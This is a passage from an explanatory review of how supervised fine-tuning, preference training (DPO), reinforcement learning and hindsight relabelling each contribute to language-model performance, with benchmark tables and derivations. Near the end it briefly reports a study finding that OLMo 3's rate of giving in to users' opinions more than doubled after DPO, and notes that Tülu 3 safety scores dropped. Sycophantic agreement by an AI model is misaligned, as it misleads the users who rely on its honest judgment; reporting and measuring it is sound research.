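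Other results suggest that length doesn't fully explain GAD's gains. On the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, the smallest Qwen model wrote about 520 tokens per answer both before training and after GAD, while its score rose from 47.3 to 49.4. Human raters also preferred GAD to SFT. In nearly all of the comparisons for three of the students, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time. People may also prefer longer answers, so this evidence isn't fully independent, but it doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Leakage is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5-Chat and GPT-4o are related, and the measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that this should favour the students trained by SFT.

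The scores also fail to separate models of clearly different ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 51.8 with SODA, slightly above GPT-5-Chat. The test must therefore be measuring mostly manner and presentation, where small students can catch up. Chen and colleagues also took the scores for SFT and GAD from Chi and colleagues without repeating the runs, so small differences between the methods may reflect differences between the two laboratories.

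The advantage over SFT is still hard to dismiss, and it seems to conflict with the fourth row of the original experiment, where DPO on pairs of teacher and student answers added almost nothing. The choice of rejected answers may explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues sampled them from a student that had already imitated GPT-4, while Chen and colleagues used the unmodified student, whose faults were more obvious. When Chen and colleagues replaced these answers with fresh samples partway through training, the smallest Qwen model's score fell from 49.2 to as low as 47.8, close to the 47.5 of plain SFT. They also started from finished chat models, which had little left to learn from imitation, whereas Sharma and colleagues' 2024 students were base models.

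These experiments don't contradict the 2024 result that a strong model's labels add little once the same model has written the demonstrations, because neither method uses such labels. But they undermine the idea that SFT is always the best use of those demonstrations.

### Why the result may not carry over to human feedback

Sharma and colleagues decline to extend their conclusion to RLHF, where they regard the gains over SFT as well documented. Their reason is that people are often better at judging answers than writing them. Someone paid to write thousands of answers may lack the motivation or knowledge to make each one detailed and insightful, but can still recognise such an answer when a model provides it. Human demonstrations are then worse than the answers people prefer, much as GPT-3.5's demonstrations were worse than the answers GPT-4 preferred, which leaves room for feedback to improve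 the model.

Sharma and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. The conjecture is consistent with InstructGPT's advantage over its SFT-only counterpart, though that advantage could have other explanations. It would be weakest where carefully chosen experts write the demonstrations, or where annotators can't judge answers any better than they could write them.

People can usually compare two answers faster than they can write one. But having a language model compare two answers can cost more than having it write one, because it has to read the prompt and both answers, which together are often longer than the prompt and a single new answer. A developer with access to GPT-4 could thus pay more for a label than for a demonstration and get less useful training data.

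These experiments also measured only instruction following. In the final version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues add that AI feedback may still be a cheap way to train for other goals, such as safe behaviour, which a win rate on AlpacaEval doesn't measure.

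## How much does each training stage add, and how should a data budget be split?

Most developers run SFT first and then train on preferences, so they need to know how much the second stage adds to good SFT and how many preference labels to buy for each demonstration. In July 2024, Yu and colleagues took two base models, Gemma-2b and LLaMA-3-8b, through SFT, offline DPO and online DPO using only public data, and published scores for every stage.

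| Model | Stage | OpenLLM average | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Base | 46.69 | – | – | – |
| | SFT | 54.78 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 6.37 |
| | Offline DPO | 55.35 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 6.58 |
| | Online DPO | 55.98 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 6.75 |
| LLaMA-3-8b | Base | 63.05 | – | – | – |
| | SFT | 68.71 | 11.3 | 17.9 | 7.58 |
| | Offline DPO | 71.28 | 19.1 | 21.8 | 8.12 |
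| | Online DPO | 71.41 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 8.19 |

On the OpenLLM average, SFT supplied 8.1 of the 9.3 points that Gemma gained over its base model (87%) and 5.7 of the 8.4 points that LLaMA gained (68%). The preference stages did much more for chat, nearly doubling LLaMA's Arena-Hard score and raising its AlpacaEval score by half. Yu and colleagues give no chat scores for the base models, so we can't compute SFT's exact share of the chat gains. For LLaMA, that share is at most 51% on Arena-Hard and 67% on AlpacaEval, the values if the base model had scored zero.

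These results support the claim that SFT captures most of the gain for knowledge and reasoning scores, but not for chat, and Yu and colleagues recommend online DPO. Stopping after SFT would have left the model well behind Meta's own instruct version of LLaMA-3-8b on Arena-Hard, at 11.3 against 20.6, although it was already slightly ahead on OpenLLM, at 68.7 against 68.3. Only the online DPO model overtook Meta's on Arena-Hard.

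The result for knowledge and reasoning is also narrow, because SFT's large share of the gain mostly reflects one skill that the demonstrations targeted directly. OpenLLM averages six tests, and about three-quarters of SFT's gain in both models came from one of them, GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. LLaMA's accuracy on that test rose from 51.6% to 76.7%. Nearly a third of the SFT examples were maths problems, many of them rewritten from GSM8K and a harder collection called MATH. On MMLU, which covers factual knowledge in 57 subjects, LLaMA fell from 65.1 to 64.2 and Gemma gained three points.

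### What made the SFT stage strong

Part of the explanation is technical. Training examples differ in length, and a simple implementation pads the short ones with blank tokens. Packing instead joins several examples into one long sequence. Loss masking leaves the user's words out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. Yu and colleagues tried these options on Gemma-2b, with 10,000 selected examples and with 1.6 million. They evaluated these development runs on an easier version of Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4o compares the model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

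| Examples | Implementation | OpenLLM average | Easier Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 46.5 | – |
| 10,000 | Padding | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | Padding, loss masking | 43.6 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | Packing | 48.0 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | Packing, loss masking | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| 1.6 million | Packing | 47.1 | 3.9 |
| 1.6 million | Packing, loss masking | 53.8 | 8.8 |

SFT with padding lowered the model's OpenLLM score. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the chat template, because every padded sequence begins with the same tokens. Loss masking made little difference with 10,000 packed examples but added 6.7 points with 1.6 million. Without masking, the larger dataset did worse than the smaller one.

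Masking matters for every comparison between SFT and preference training, because DPO computes its loss on the answers only. An experimenter who leaves masking out of the SFT stage and then adds DPO will credit preference training with gains that SFT with masking would have produced. The larger dataset also helped, but its 1.6 million examples included the maths problems, while the 10,000 were a general selection. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the amount of data and how much from its content.

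### How far do on-policy pairs go?

Yu and colleagues also measured how many preference pairs Gemma-2b needed. They ran offline DPO on 10,000 random pairs from a public mixture, which raised the easier Arena-Hard score from 8.8 to 12.7. Starting from that checkpoint, they ran online DPO on newly sampled pairs. The score did not change with 1,000 new pairs, but it rose to 13.4 with 5,000 and 14.6 with 10,000. Offline DPO on 100,000 pairs scored 14.9.

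So 20,000 pairs, half of them on-policy, did almost as well on chat as 100,000 offline pairs. But on OpenLLM, the on-policy pairs left the score at 55.3, while the 100,000 offline pairs reached 56.0. Yu and colleagues reason that a model is unlikely to gain new knowledge from its own answers.

The chat result is weaker evidence for on-policy sampling than it appears, because the on-policy and offline pairs had different prompts. The on-policy prompts were all general instructions from UltraFeedback. About two-thirds of the offline pairs came from two older datasets, one of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and one of Reddit summaries, whose prompts look much less like Arena-Hard's questions. A run with another 10,000 offline pairs from UltraFeedback would have separated the effect of on-policy sampling from the effect of the prompts. On-policy sampling also reduces the number of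 pairs needed but not the computation, since the model writes five answers for every on-policy pair.

More pairs helped in the offline stage. Training on 100,000 randomly chosen pairs worked better than training on the best 10,000 pairs selected by any of five methods. With a fixed set of pairs, extra training steps soon stopped helping, but with a larger set they helped for longer. The whole offline stage still took much less time than SFT. On four GPUs, SFT of LLaMA-3-8b took 56 hours and offline DPO took 11.

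### Splitting a fixed budget

Yu and colleagues had almost two million free demonstrations, but a developer who has to pay for data must decide how to split a limited budget. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this problem in *Balancing the Budget*, using over 1,000 training runs. They set a budget of between 100 and 20,000 examples, allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of it to demonstrations and the rest to preference pairs, and ran SFT followed by DPO. For example, with a budget of 10,000 and a 25% share for demonstrations, the model received 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 pairs. They mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used smaller models from both families as a check.

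They trained models for one task at a time: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions (such as writing exactly three paragraphs) or solving GSM8K problems. For each task, either people or models produced both the demonstrations and the preference data.

Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, models generally improved as the share of preference pairs grew, as long as some SFT remained. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. The pattern was similar when Raghavendra and colleagues replaced DPO with KTO, another offline preference method. In maths, however, they note that even the best split improved only modestly on pure SFT.

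Some features of the design favour preference pairs at large budgets. A pair counts as one example but contains two answers. In the summarisation task, the demonstrations were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and the model was scored on how often GPT-4o preferred its summary to the user's. A model that imitated those users perfectly would win only half the time. Sharma and colleagues also expect feedback to help in this situation, where the demonstrations are worse than the answers the judge prefers. In maths, the SFT prompts came from GSM8K's training set of about 7,500 problems, so larger SFT budgets had to reuse problems with new solutions, while the preference prompts came from a separate, much larger collection.

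### The cold-start problem

Models trained only on preference pairs did poorly. Those with 1 or 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama eventually improved at summarising and following instructions as the number of pairs grew, but only modestly at maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Tunstall and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained Zephyr without SFT.

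Allocating less than 10% of the data budget to an initial SFT stage raised GSM8K results by 15 to 20%. On tasks that are mostly about style, the benefit of this stage was more gradual.

In one of their test questions, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B replied only that the boots cost $200. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it laid out the steps neatly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and answered $94. After DPO on 10,000 pairs without SFT, it wrote a muddled equation and then repeated the same line over and over. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations and DPO on 9,000 pairs, it reached $104 in the required format.

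Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each model and found the same pattern. DPO alone produced some step-by-step working, but the answers rambled, averaging 568 characters compared with 457 in the training data and 446 for the model that had SFT first.

They attribute the problem to the reference policy. DPO discourages large departures from the model it starts with, and the base model often answers maths questions with just a word or phrase. SFT moves the model to the step-by-step format, which DPO can then refine. If this explanation is right, a smaller $\beta$ should help a model without SFT because it allows larger departures, and it did help, but only slightly.

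The cold start may also be partly due to a mismatch between the maths pairs and the student. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled the answers from a Llama-3.1-8B that had already undergone SFT on 1,000 maths demonstrations. The pairs were therefore close to on-policy for a student that started with the same 1,000 demonstrations, but both answers in every pair were in a style the untrained base model rarely produced. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* reports a similar mismatch, in which DPO failed for students that gave the correct solutions a low probability. The maths budgets are also incomplete, because even the runs without any SFT used pairs that took 1,000 demonstrations to produce.

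The cold-start problem concerns offline preference training. It does not show that every kind of reinforcement learning needs SFT first, since developers have trained base models directly with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Modern base models may also have already learned some of what SFT teaches, because some developers now include instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of pretraining.

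### What an example costs

Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each maths demonstration written by GPT-4o, about twice the $0.0011 they paid for each preference label. A budget counted in examples ignores this difference. At those prices, $10 buys about 4,300 demonstrations, 9,100 labels, or a mix of 1,000 demonstrations and 7,000 labels.

Sharma and colleagues argued that a model's label can cost more than its demonstration, because the judge has to read two answers. Here, the demonstrations cost more, probably because a maths solution takes many tokens to write and the judge returned only a score and a short reason. The students' own answers came from a small local model and added little to the total cost.

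Raghavendra and colleagues cite published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference label. By those figures, a demonstration costs 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a label, so labels are not always cheaper. Both estimates are for fairly simple tasks, and an expert's solution to a hard problem would cost far more.

The results were also recalculated for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At most ratios, the best plan was still a little SFT followed by mostly preference data. It was better to buy demonstrations when the total budget was small or when a demonstration cost much less than a label.

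The study ignores the cost of training, which is reasonable only for human data. Training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or roughly $0.0002 per example. That is negligible compared with the price of a human label but nearly a fifth of the price of a GPT-4o label. The share would rise for larger models, and Raghavendra and colleagues tested none above 10 billion parameters. They also used only offline methods, so their results do not show how to split a budget when the model keeps generating new pairs for a judge.

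### A very small model

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found almost no benefit from preference training in a much smaller model. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, using 283,000 labelled pairs. For DPO, they treated the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

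| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

They ran each setting once, and the whole range is under 0.6 points, so the ranking may be noise. There was no cold start either. Feng and Yang explain that the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one in this task. With the loss that they write down, which has no reference policy, the resemblance is nearly an identity. The probabilities of the two labels, $p_w$ and $p_l$, sum to one, so both losses depend only on the log-odds $z$:

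$$z = \log\frac{p_w}{p_l}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_w = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

At $\beta = 1$ the two are the same function, and other values only rescale $z$. The rejected label adds no information beyond the correct label. Neither label can fall outside the model's support, so the usual reason for a cold start doesn't apply. The result is a useful check on the mathematics but provides little evidence about open-ended answers, where a rejected answer is one of many possible mistakes.

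Their second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, was open-ended but had little data, with 131 poems for training and 97 preference pairs. DPO raised a measure of character overlap with the original from about 41.8 to 41.9, less than the variation between random seeds. Making 325 pairs from only 65 prompts gave no gain.

Using more SFT data and updating all the parameters each improved accuracy more than adding DPO. Increasing the SFT data tenfold, from 28,300 to 283,000 examples, raised accuracy on the Quora task from 83.9% to 88.7%. Updating all the parameters instead of using LoRA added 2.2 points after SFT. DPO added 0.8 points to the LoRA model and 0.2 to the fully trained one. Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so if larger models show the same pattern, their SFT baselines may have been somewhat weak, which would make preference data look somewhat more valuable than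 it is.

### Stage scores from complete recipes

Large open projects better show what each stage adds at full scale. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or an instruction has been followed. Their preference data mixed answers from the SFT model with answers from other models. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

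| Model | Average | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

DPO added two to four points to the average, and much of that came from chat. AlpacaEval alone accounts for 43% of DPO's gain in the 8B average, 54% at 70B and about 90% at 405B. This agrees with the LLaMA-3-8b results of Yu and colleagues. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, so longer answers should explain little of the improvement. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the stage as a large boost to the model's "chattiness" that also improves other skills.

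The maths gains are harder to reconcile with the idea that feedback only makes up for weak demonstrations. GPT-4o wrote about two-thirds of Tülu 3's maths demonstrations and also judged the preference pairs, yet DPO raised the MATH score by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B. At 405B, DPO lowered the score by 3.5 points, and RLVR more than made up the loss.

Lambert and colleagues do not include the base models in these comparisons, so we can't tell from their results what share of the total gain came from SFT. Their average scores also hide a drop in safety scores, which fell after DPO at all three model sizes, by nearly six points in the 8B model.

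A year later, the Allen Institute for AI, which had led the work on Tülu 3, released OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions built on the same base models. The Think version writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and in the last stage a language model judged responses to open-ended prompts. The table again shows the stages in order. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

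| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Think 32B (3.1) | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B (3.1) | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

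Think 7B scored 57.6 on AIME after SFT and 64.6 at the end of training, so if the base model would have scored about zero, SFT supplied nearly 90% of the final score. The same calculation gives at most 22% for Instruct 7B. The two models had the same size, base model and order of training stages, but the demonstrations for Think contained full reasoning by strong reasoning models, while those for Instruct had the reasoning removed.

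The Instruct model also began from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which solved more than half of these problems when it could reason at length. After it was trained to answer directly, the model solved 7% of them. Some of the later gain from DPO and RLVR may therefore have come from recovering ability the model already had. In such cases, SFT's share of the gain depends heavily on what the demonstrations contain.

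### Is more SFT a substitute for the later stages?

We can't tell from stage scores alone whether preference training is needed, because the later stages also add data. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a development version of Think 7B. Following the approach of Geng and colleagues, they paired a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The SFT model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More SFT on the Qwen3-32B answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

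They suspect that the new answers were worse than the demonstrations the model had already seen. But Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on the same tests, so the student still had much to learn from that teacher. Plain SFT on these answers evidently did not transfer the teacher's extra ability. Tunstall et al. and Geng et al. found the same pattern, but this model had already trained on 2.3 million demonstrations. The contrast with the rejected answers must have supplied something that imitating the preferred ones did not.

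Ettinger and colleagues also ran the two later stages separately and together on Think 7B, which avoids crediting a stage just for its place in the sequence.

| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without RLVR | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| With RLVR | 71.9 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points by itself and 2.2 when RLVR followed. RLVR added 1.8 points by itself and 1.4 after DPO, so their contributions overlap only slightly. In these averages, RLVR reached a higher final score after DPO because it started from a higher one, but the improvement was a little smaller. Ettinger and colleagues write instead that reinforcement learning yields greater improvements after DPO. They ran each combination only once, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

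Other projects order the stages differently. Apertus 1.5 8B, a model examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO. A stage's measured contribution in one recipe may not carry over to another.

Benchmark averages can also miss unwanted changes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often OLMo 3 7B gives in to a user's opinion. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Preference pairs chosen by a GPT judge raised the rate less than pairs contrasting a large model's answer with a small one's.

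### Why large recipes use so many demonstrations

Raghavendra and colleagues recommend spending most of a budget on preference data, but the large recipes use more SFT data. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts for SFT and 354,000 preference pairs, or nearly three to one. OLMo 3 Think used 2.3 million demonstrations and 200,000 pairs, or eleven to one, and the ratio for the Instruct version was about eight to one.

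The two are less contradictory than their ratios make them appear. Raghavendra and colleagues trained for one narrow task at a time and stopped at 20,000 examples, whereas a general assistant has to learn the format and method of many tasks, each of which needs its own demonstrations. The large recipes also use far more preference pairs, in absolute terms, than that study's largest budget. Their developers could collect existing demonstrations or generate new ones cheaply, so they had little reason to economise on them. More preference pairs are not always better, either. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping DPO early was important, and they tuned the number of pairs. The advice to favour preferences thus applies to someone paying for a few thousand examples of one skill, and extending that ratio to millions of examples would go well beyond the evidence.

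At that scale, computation becomes the more important budget. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, one SFT run took 36 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. A DPO run took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 1,150 GPU-hours, and raised the AIME 2025 score by 4.5 points. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That added another 5.6 points on AIME and 20 on a harder test of following precise instructions, but lost 5 on AlpacaEval. Offline DPO took by far the least compute to run, though its figure excludes generating the preference pairs. Its gains also came earlier in training, when points are usually easier to gain.

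## Can feedback be learned from with an ordinary supervised loss?

The recipes above switch from SFT to a different loss once they use feedback. Several groups have instead kept the SFT loss, or most of it, and put the feedback into the training data. Their results help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of who wrote the answers.

The idea comes partly from robotics. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one example, the robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts in some tape instead. The attempt earns no reward, but it is a good demonstration of putting tape in a bowl. Hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017, uses such failures by changing the recorded goal to the outcome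 the robot reached. This way, even a robot that almost never succeeds can learn from its attempts.

### Rewriting the instruction

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), treats the instruction as the goal and the answer as the attempt. One of their questions is how many of nine listed things, including a blackberry, a clarinet and a plum, are fruits. The right answer is 6.

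1. The model receives the question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and samples an answer.
2. A script compares the answer with the known one.
3. If the model answered 6, the instruction stays the same. If it answered 5, the script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which 5 satisfies.
4. The model trains on all the resulting pairs for ten passes, and then the cycle starts again with new samples.

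At test time, the model only ever receives the first instruction.

The loss is the SFT loss plus two smaller terms. An entropy term keeps the model's answers varied, so that later rounds can still turn up new ones. A contrastive term teaches the model to match each answer to its own prompt. If $x_i$ is the question together with its instruction, this term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_k \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_k)}$$

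Suppose a batch contains the fruit question twice, once with each instruction, and the model gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.3 under both. The loss term for that answer is 0.69. If the probability rises to 0.6 under the first instruction and falls to 0.1 under the second, the term drops to 0.15. HIR's loss therefore contains a negative gradient, because it lowers the probability of an answer under instructions that the answer doesn't fit.

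### Results on twelve reasoning tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-large separately on twelve tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. They compared HIR to PPO, SFT on the correct answers, and filtered imitation, which keeps only the correct samples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on seven of the tasks and the average over all twelve.

| Task | Before training | SFT | HIR | Filtered imitation | PPO |
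|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled objects (3) | 29.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled objects (5) | 15.6 | 17.0 | 61.2 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects (7) | 6.6 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 66.7 | 11.0 |
| Coloured objects | 20.0 | 90.0 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 30.0 |
| Object counting | 31.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 33.0 |
| Word sorting | 1.1 | 24.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
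| Average of all twelve | 26.8 | 64.1 | 67.7 | 56.2 | 34.7 |

HIR's lead over SFT comes entirely from the two harder versions of one task, in which five or seven players swap balls and the model has to say who ends up with which. SFT scored near chance on both. On the other ten tasks, SFT leads 73.9 to 70.8. HIR's results on the two ball-swapping tasks are also erratic. With the smaller FLAN-T5-base, HIR scored 36.8 with five players but 68.3 with seven, which ought to be harder. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, so HIR's lead may be partly luck.

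Still, HIR came impressively close to SFT, given that the only correct answers it trained on were the model's own. This is partly because ten of the twelve tasks are multiple choice. The model will often pick the right option by chance, and once the script has confirmed it, that answer is as informative as a demonstration. Word sorting requires a whole list in the right order, which the model managed 1.1% of the time before training. The feedback then almost always shows only that a list was wrong, while a demonstration provides the right one. As in the case with four answers, feedback can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives.

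The PPO result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. PPO received the same verdicts as filtered imitation, but on half of the tasks it ended within two points of its starting score. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 settings on one task and used the best for all twelve. The learning rate they chose was the lowest of the four they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. They also froze all but two of the model's layers.

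The comparison with filtered imitation is more informative, because both methods used the same code and settings. HIR scored higher on nine tasks, lower on one and the same on two, and led by 11.5 points on average. Keeping the wrong answers evidently helped. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test HIR without the contrastive term, so some of the gain may come from that term's negative gradient rather than from the new instructions.

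HIR also depended on its other components. Removing the entropy term cut accuracy on geometric shapes from 90.3% to 47.2%. Removing label smoothing, which stops the model from becoming completely certain of any token, cut accuracy on a three-object logic task from 91.7% to 23.3%, lower than before training.

### Whose answers does hindsight use?

The model being trained generated every answer in HIR's training data, sampling new ones in each round. The experiment therefore suggests that a mostly supervised loss can be enough to learn from feedback, but it doesn't show that off-policy answers can be enough. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also distinguishes the loss from the source of the data, noting that fitting a robot's action labels is still supervised learning even when the policy collected the data.

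Relabelling makes the data slightly off-policy. The model wrote its wrong answers when asked for correct ones, so a wrong answer paired with the new instruction is not a sample of what the model would write for that instruction. HIR does not correct for this mismatch, but Xu and colleagues weight each of the robot's actions by how much more or less likely it is under the new instruction than under the original.

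Xu and colleagues also show that hindsight can work without a supervised loss. They train with GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. When most attempts fail, a vision-language model is shown a video of one of them and identifies the task the robot completed, then scores the whole group on that task. On simulated tasks, this matched plain GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a physical robot, it raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while plain GRPO reached 22%. Much of the benefit of hindsight therefore seems to come from making failed attempts usable, whichever loss is applied.

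### Learning from answers already collected

A related method needs no samples from the model being trained. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) used three existing human preference datasets, covering question answering, dialogue, and summaries of Reddit posts. They turned each preference pair into a single text containing the prompt, the word "Bad" with the rejected answer, and the word "Good" with the preferred one. Some texts used longer phrases instead of "Bad" and "Good", or put the preferred answer first.

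The model then trains on these texts with the ordinary loss, which covers the answers but not the feedback words. When it predicts the second answer, the first answer and its label are in its context, so it can learn how the two answers differ. To stop the model from copying the first answer, Liu and colleagues hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. In use, the only feedback in the prompt is the word "Good", and the model writes an answer to match.

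Seventy-five hired raters compared the resulting models with four alternatives trained on the same preferences. Conditional SFT gives the model one answer at a time, labelled as good or bad. SFT with unlikelihood adds a term that directly lowers the probability of rejected answers. Each cell shows the percentage of comparisons that Chain of Hindsight won, then the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

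| Compared with | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | 44.0 – 28.2 | 39.4 – 19.1 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 – 29.6 | 36.8 – 22.1 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 – 21.4 | 56.0 – 13.9 |
| PPO with a reward model | 45.3 – 30.8 | 36.9 – 23.4 |

PPO was a more credible baseline here than in the HIR experiment, since it came second on both automatic tests. Conditional SFT is close to HIR's relabelling, and Liu and colleagues describe HIR as a special case of their method with only one answer in the chain. Their method beat conditional SFT, which suggests that putting both answers in one text helps.

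Unlikelihood training lost to Chain of Hindsight by at least as much as the pretrained model did, which is a reason for caution about negative gradients. Unlike DPO, an unlikelihood term has no reference policy and no weight that shrinks as the ranking improves.

Liu and colleagues also compared Chain of Hindsight with Koala, a model made by SFT on ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT. Raters judged the two about equally good, although Chain of Hindsight's training answers came from much weaker models than ChatGPT. Plain SFT on those weaker answers did much worse. Training on both datasets produced a model that beat Koala. Like the later work of Geng and colleagues, this shows that comparisons between mediocre answers can teach a model more than imitating the better ones.

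Chain of Hindsight was slightly worse than SFT for the smallest models. It also does not show what fresh samples would have added. The PPO model learned from its own samples, but it used a different loss and a learned reward, so its weaker performance is weak evidence about sampling alone. Isolating the value of on-policy data requires experiments that vary the sampling and keep the loss fixed.

### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

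Both methods add information about failures to SFT. Filtered imitation discards the failures but is still closely related to reinforcement learning. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) state the connection in their essay *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, and Qin and Springenberg (2025) derive it for language models in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.

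Suppose that a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the answers and that the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the new policy's own answers. Importance weighting, which multiplies each old answer by how much more likely it has become, expresses the same quantity in terms of the old answers:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; r(x,y)\right]$$

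This works only if the reference policy gives some probability to every answer that the new policy can write. The next step uses the fact that $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for every positive number $u$. Applying it to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x,y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + C$$

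where $C$ collects everything that doesn't depend on the new policy. Maximising this expression is an old method called reward-weighted regression, which is SFT with each answer weighted by its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the wrong answers drop out entirely:

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{y \in D^+}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + C$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of correct answers and $c$ is the reference policy's success rate. The expectation is the negative of the SFT loss on the correct answers, so lowering that loss raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

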